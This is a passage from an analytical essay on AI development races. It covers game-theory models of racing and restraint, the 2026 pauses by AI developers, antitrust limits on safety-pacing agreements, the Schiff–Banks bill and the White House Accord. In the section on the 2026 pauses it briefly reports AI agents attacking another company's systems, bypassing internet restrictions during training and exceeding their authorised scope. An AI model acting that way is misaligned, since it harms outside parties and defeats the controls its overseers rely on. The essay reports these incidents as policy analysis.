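Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect to lose from it. Suppose three equal firms compete for a $1 trillion prize, with a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them $400 billion. Each expects to win $167 billion and lose $200 billion, a net loss of $33 billion, so all three would be better off if nobody had started. But if one firm leaves and the other two continue with a 45% chance of catastrophe, the firm that left expects to lose $180 billion with no chance of the prize, so each firm stays in. UChicago Harris (2026), a summary from the authors' university, uses this result to explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing billions of dollars in it.

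In the model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up development, but it makes development safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda, one of the authors, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager ask a related question about the price of compute in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). In their model, a developer's performance is p = B·X_p^β, where X_p is the compute it uses to improve its system. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are A·X_s^α/p^θ, where X_s is the compute it uses for safety. A and B measure how productive safety work and performance work are, respectively, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

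If α and β are both 0.5 and a developer quadruples both kinds of compute, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 4^(0.5 − 0.5θ). The odds rise by 41% if θ is 0.5 and fall by 29% if θ is 1.5. More expensive compute therefore makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. Nobody has measured θ well for frontier models, so this model can't show whether limits on chips would improve safety.

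Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount on compute for one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it is able to be careful. A moderate discount can raise the risk. So can a discount for a somewhat more careful developer, if its less careful rival neglects safety to keep up. They tested these claims on selected values and did not prove them. They also warn that the result for a large discount fails if the favoured developer wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake. The findings complicate the idea that investors make AI safer by backing a careful company, since cheap cloud computing from an investor works like a discount on compute.

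### When two rivals can hold back together

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and cannot react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Each firm has a top speed of 1, and safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g. The risk of disaster begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, and it stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α as it improves and shrink at rate β as its rival improves.

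The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. The model expresses that danger as a single constant hazard and compares it with two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms race. If it is above 1, racing at all times is no longer stable, and the firms can keep pace with safety without government intervention. Between the two thresholds, either outcome is possible.

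In that middle range, both firms would rather hold back, but neither can make that happen alone. If a firm slows down and its rival never does, it gains a short period of safety but loses its lead. In one example, this is worth about 1.5% less to the leader than racing. The outcome can therefore depend on what each firm expects the other to do, even when the danger and the profits stay the same. Faster safety research also leads firms to hold back at much lower levels of danger. If g rises to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

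Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can see its rival's progress only after a delay of L months, the rival can speed up unnoticed and gain a lead of L(1 − g). With a six-month delay and g at 0.5, that lead equals three months of work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who track unreleased models. Firms can still hold back despite any delay if the danger is high enough, and they race even without a delay if it is too low.

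Armstrong's result that knowledge makes races more dangerous does not contradict this one, because the models describe different situations. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to take less care. Firms that watch each other continuously can respond when a rival speeds up, and the expected response can deter either from doing so. AI developers release models every few months, so they are probably more like the firms that watch each other. But that model covers only two firms. With five, each would have to watch four others, and restraint would probably be harder to sustain.

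Racing may also make restraint harder by reducing openness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks.

### Why a sole developer could be more dangerous

Outsiders can compare a developer with its rivals. Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, for example, showed which developers had room to improve. A sole developer could present a poor result as the best anyone could achieve, and nobody could easily prove otherwise.

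Whether having several developers spreads the risk of mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. If one error anywhere could cause a worldwide disaster, more developers mean more chances for it to happen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes this as the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one would do so is 27% with three developers and 41% with five.

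Having fewer developers, however, increases the risk from mistakes that do their damage through widespread use, such as a hidden flaw in a model that most hospitals and banks rely on. If each developer's model has a 10% chance of containing the flaw, the chance that every user is affected is 10% with one developer and 0.1% with three independent developers. The true chance with three would be higher, because developers use similar methods and data and sometimes train on one another's outputs. Even so, a customer with a second supplier could switch while the first repaired its model.

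A sole developer would also have a great deal of power, because it would decide who could use the most capable AI and on what terms, and anyone it refused would have no alternative. Regulators would depend on it for much of what they knew about the technology. Government ownership would not solve this, since it would give the same control to people who already run the police and the army. The race models count only accidents, so they favour a monopoly more than they would if they also counted abuse of power.

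Reducing the field to a single developer may not be possible anyway. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a 2020 survey found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most of them were never near the frontier, but if the leading American developers merged, the combined company would still have close rivals in China.

Adding a developer can even help if the new one is careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project can improve welfare in some circumstances by offering a safer route to the technology and encouraging private competitors to be more cautious. However, a government running such a project might not stay cautious for long if it felt it was losing a race with another country.

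The race models also leave out most of what buyers want. In Armstrong's model, the fastest team wins and customers play no part. In Tsoy's model, firms competing for customers spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit. Jensen and colleagues allow for customer demand for safety through θ, which can be low or negative when only safe systems sell, as with self-driving cars. Developers then face little or no trade-off between performance and safety, and can stay safe even when they are evenly matched.

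Much of the disagreement is about whether buyers notice the danger. Customers will pay for a model that does not lose their data, but they have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect only strangers. Having fewer developers might then lead to worse products with more everyday errors, but a lower risk of catastrophe.

### What the developers did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles Armstrong's case in which all developers know each other's capabilities and the leader's care depends on the size of its lead. It also fits Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each lab gains by speeding up again.

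The change fits less well with the prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals should slow down when one company commits to caution. If Anthropic had seen its rivals slow down, it would have had a good reason to keep its promise. But the prediction is about credible commitments, and a commitment is not very credible if the company can rewrite it. The episode is therefore only weak evidence against the theory, but fairly good evidence that voluntary promises do not meet the theory's conditions.

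Both companies paused some work later that year, though neither had a long lead. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face. It then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

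OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training. It announced that it was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

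These pauses look more like the behaviour Fudenberg and Koh expect when the danger is high enough, with a leading firm stopping until safety catches up. They do not fit a race in which every developer always goes at full speed. Gan's model can also accommodate them, because a serious incident could convince a lab that a short delay was worth more than the high hurdle of 8.3% a month.

A simpler explanation for the pauses is that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits, political pressure and the loss of customers. A company with no competitors would probably have stopped to fix the problem too. The pauses therefore show that competition did not prevent restraint after a visible failure, but they are much weaker evidence about restraint before one, which would matter most in a catastrophe.

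The pauses that had a stated length were also short. *To regulate or not* (2019) treats races with a near finish separately from races with a distant one. A two-week pause would barely set a developer back if the decisive model is years away, but it could lose the developer the race if a rival is a month from finishing, so the same company might pause in the first situation and refuse in the second.

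OpenAI's shelved release fits poorly with the idea that falling behind makes developers reckless. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026) ranked it first on the firm's own index of model performance. OpenAI held back its new model while a competitor's led that index. Concern for customers and liability explains this better than the assumption that developers win only by moving fast.

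But a developer can withhold a product without slowing its research. The Next Web reported in October that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released. When developers keep strong models private, rivals find it harder to judge how far ahead those developers are. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, this makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, even if each decision to withhold a model is cautious.

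It is too early to tell whether OpenAI's rivals slowed down in response to its pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but it must have started work on that model long before the pause. Amodei called in September for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Altman agreed. Their statements fit the middle range of the two-firm model, in which both firms prefer to hold back but neither wants to do so alone. Companies might also make such statements if they wanted credit for caution without slowing down.

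None of these events tests whether fewer developers would be safer, because the number of leading developers hardly changed. A merger between two of them, or the exit of one, would be a better test. The main version of Gan's model predicts that the remaining labs would put a smaller share of their compute into capability research. The version with a fixed danger per lab predicts a smaller change, or an increase if four labs became three. Outsiders could check these predictions only if developers published how they divide their compute, as Anthropic has proposed.

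## Antitrust law and agreements among AI companies on safety

If each developer would slow down only when its rivals did, the obvious remedy is a pacing agreement, a promise by all of them to limit how fast they raise model capability. But companies that agree to hold back a product are also behaving like a cartel.

Suppose three developers each spend $10 billion a year on research, and half of that mostly serves to win customers from the other two. If all three agree to halve their research, together they save $15 billion a year and keep roughly the same customers, who wait longer for better models. The agreement might also make a catastrophe less likely. But three companies that cared only about profit would sign the same agreement, so a court could not tell from its terms whether its purpose was safety or profit.

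### How American courts would judge a pacing agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price fixing, dividing up customers and plain agreements to produce less as illegal "per se", so a plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed. They judge most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also has a competitive benefit, and the plaintiff can respond that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. If this doesn't settle the case, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

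The law firm Holland & Knight thinks that a court could classify an agreement to pace AI development as an output restriction, in which case a safety justification probably would not make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they agreed to invest jointly in safety research while each set its own development schedule. Executives can go to prison for per se violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

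Even the rule of reason might offer safety agreements little protection. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the rule of reason concerns only effects on competition. If a pacing agreement cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%, a court following that decision would probably not count the improvement. The companies would need to show a competitive benefit, such as customers buying more AI because they trusted it more.

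### The protection companies already have

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a venture also face only actual damages, not triple damages. However, the act generally does not cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a limit on training would. It also suits formal ventures better than quick, informal exchanges, such as a researcher calling a colleague at another laboratory about a newly found flaw.

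Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew a 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote. A letter also doesn't bind private plaintiffs and often takes months to get, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. That article was written by people who helped develop the exemption now before Congress, so they have an interest in showing that current law is inadequate.

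The best precedent for safety agreements among AI companies is the sharing of information about cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that sharing technical details, such as the signature of an attack, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies still worried about private lawsuits, so in December 2015 Congress passed a law that explicitly protected this kind of sharing. Neither measure covers most of the new risks from AI models. In late 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

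### The European position

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit "technical development". But it exempts an agreement that improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies. If they are wrong, the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

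Two earlier cases suggest how the European Commission might treat safety agreements among AI companies. In 1999 it allowed washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum. An agreement not to release untested models looks more like the washing-machine agreement, because it sets a minimum standard. Agreeing to limit training looks more like what the carmakers did, because it stops companies from improving their products, although the purpose would be very different.

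### Kinds of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

Lawyers writing on Mondaq draw the line between technical information and decisions about products. The table applies that distinction to American law.

| Cooperation | Example | Legal risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Warning rivals about accounts used for distillation | Low | The companies also exchange prices or business plans |
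| Common tests | Agreeing how to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack | Low to moderate | Large companies design a test that suits their own models |
| Joint safety research | Paying for a shared study of how models deceive testers | Low to moderate | Partners stop competing to make safer models |
| Agreed release conditions | Promising not to release a model until it passes a test | High | Everyone delays, and customers lose the benefit of competition |
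| Agreed limits on training | Capping the compute each company uses for its next model | Very high | Rivals save money together by not improving |

Joint safety research among AI developers could slow the work it is meant to speed up. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

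Legal worries can also discourage low-risk cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Just Security cites testimony by its director, Chris Meserole, that members had talked cautiously about how to identify distillation but not about how to counter it. Rivalry may explain some of this reluctance, since companies have their own reasons to withhold information from competitors.

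### The dispute of autumn 2026

Amodei's September essay drew public attention to the legal question. As a second step, after embedded evaluators, he proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that reached a certain level of hacking ability would need specified safety certifications before further development or release. Companies might also limit training compute, the kinds of training runs they carry out or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government support, possibly including an antitrust waiver. His third step was coordination that included non-democratic governments.

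Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the industry should slow down, according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026). President Trump dismissed the calls two days after the essay appeared. Amodei had written of a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, but the companies seem to have requested more. They asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

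Competition officials of both parties were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies would be protecting themselves from competitors. Lina Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing law already covers dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that developers could make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate safety cooperation, so no exemption was needed.

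Kanter is probably right about threat data and shared tests, but his argument doesn't resolve the racing problem. Although a developer can always test its own model for longer, it can't on its own stop a rival from using those extra weeks to get ahead. An agreement that solved this would be one of the riskiest kinds under antitrust law.

Stanley Woodward, who now oversees the antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that has a concrete concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than one might think from the debate over a waiver.

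Most of the antitrust experts who replied to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One pointed out that the engineers' case arguably prevents the agencies from trading competition against safety, which makes guidance on a slowdown harder to write than guidance on sharing data. The Chamber chose the panel, so the replies are only weak evidence of what the profession thinks. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules (Grande, 2026), but the agencies do not appear to have issued guidance by then.

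### The Schiff–Banks bill

Congress was considering an exemption before Amodei's essay. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced one on 23 July. The official text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), goes well beyond the distillation attacks that its sponsors emphasised. It would protect two kinds of cooperation:

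- sharing information or assistance in good faith to deal with a listed AI security risk
- agreements to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, if their exclusive purpose is to reduce such a risk and the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing

The listed risks include theft by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer control. They also include AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these. The bill would therefore cover many of the pacing agreements Amodei has in mind.

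The companies would have to prove good faith and an exclusive safety purpose if someone sued them. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. These safeguards are real, but companies would only have to give notice, not wait for approval, and the public could not see the notice. The bill sets no time limit on a delay and does not require that smaller developers be allowed to take part.

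The exclusive-purpose test would also be hard to apply to a pact like the one in the opening example. The companies could sincerely want more time for safety and also be pleased to save $15 billion. The bill defines "exclusive" to allow an insubstantial part of an action to serve other purposes, so a court would have to decide whether the savings were a purpose or just a side effect.

An earlier version gave regulators more control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta proposed for the annual defence bill in June, would have required companies to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Companies would have lost the exemption if either agency determined they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Under the July bill, the FTC has no such role.

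Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the title suggests that the exemption had since run into trouble. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) lists referral to the Judiciary Committee as the latest step for the separate Senate bill, S. 5105. Google is the only frontier developer among the supporters named in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

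### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers as internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns.

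Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop models. Schiff replied in October that profit and competition make self-policing inadequate, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

Because of that omission, Gan's model predicts that the Accord will not slow the race. A laboratory that speeds up improves its odds of winning the commercial prize but bears only part of the extra danger. Better audits could even lead laboratories to go faster. If audits caused every laboratory to raise safety work from 5% to 25% of its compute, the model predicts that capability research would rise from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited speed.

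The size of this effect is doubtful. If the laboratories used 75% of their compute for capability research and 25% for safety, they would have none left to serve customers, and no real company could keep that up for long.

Audits could also slow development in a way the model does not include, because an auditor might find a dangerous flaw and persuade the board to delay a release. If rivals could see one another's audit results, each might feel safer slowing down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the Accord does not require companies to publish the results. Gan's basic point still seems right, because audits alone leave in place most of the reward for arriving first.

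### Whether safety rules protect the leading companies

Critics think the leading companies want rules because rules would hurt their competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only established developers could afford the compliance costs, and that open-source models may be the real target. It adds that a slowdown would let unprofitable companies cut spending without fear of being overtaken. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

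The argument about costs has some merit. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's compute bill at its third-quarter rate. The same contract would take 40% of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million a year. No law requires such an expensive contract, but a law requiring a similar level of evaluation from every developer would shut out most newcomers.

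Developers reply that the rules should apply only to the largest companies or the most capable models. In 2023 Altman said that regulation should exempt small start-ups and open-source models below a capability threshold. In 2025 Anthropic proposed limiting disclosure duties to developers above a size threshold, such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending. Amodei argues for regulation on the ground that a voluntary agreement would not bind companies that refused to join.

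State laws have partly adopted this approach. California's $500 million revenue threshold spares most start-ups its heavier duties, which weakens the claim that the current laws protect incumbents. But a growing company takes on the full cost as soon as it passes the threshold, and a small company with a dangerous model faces lighter duties until then. A threshold based on capability would apply the heavier duties to that small company, but it could also impose high costs on a small developer that had found a cheap way to train a strong model.

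According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Its obligations would depend on what a system can do and, WLRN reports, on a company's revenue and resources. In September the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December.

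Whether a pacing rule protects the leaders also depends on what it limits. Requiring every company to halve its research keeps the leader ahead, while a ceiling on capability makes the leaders stop as the others catch up. Open-weight models trail by about half a year, so a six-month ceiling could bring some of them close to the frontier. Companies could therefore propose a ceiling to show they are not building a cartel, though the leaders may be less willing to accept one because they would have more to lose.

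### Designs that could reduce both dangers

A limit set by the government would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of a private agreement. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for such a limit. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senators have discussed a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, government auditors, and a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a release, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Trump suggested he would not sign new AI rules.

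Government control does not prevent industry capture. If officials rely on the leading developers to write the tests, the rules may favor those developers. Officials should choose the evaluators and publish the criteria, and the state could pay for small companies' evaluations.

Companies could reduce their antitrust risk without waiting for a new law by working through a standards body open to every developer, including makers of open-weight models. The body could publish its tests and let each company decide separately whether to release a model that failed. This would be legally safer than agreeing to delay releases, but it would do less to stop a race because a company could ignore the results.

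If Congress wants to permit agreed delays, it could strengthen the Schiff–Banks bill in several ways:

- Publish a version of each notice with the sensitive details removed.
- Make each delay expire after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless the Justice Department renews it.
- Give smaller developers a right to join on the same terms.
- Have an independent evaluator collect the companies' confidential data and tell the others only whether each one had complied.
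- Expressly exclude agreements on prices or on service for existing models.

The last condition would let companies keep competing for customers with their existing models. Gan points out that slower research would free compute for serving customers, which could increase the supply of those models while the next generation is delayed.

None of these designs would bind developers in China. If Chinese companies did not slow down too, an American slowdown would protect the public less, but it would give American companies less power over prices because customers could switch to Chinese open-weight models. A shared ceiling agreed on by the two governments would do more for safety but remove some of that competition, so regulators would have to watch prices more closely.
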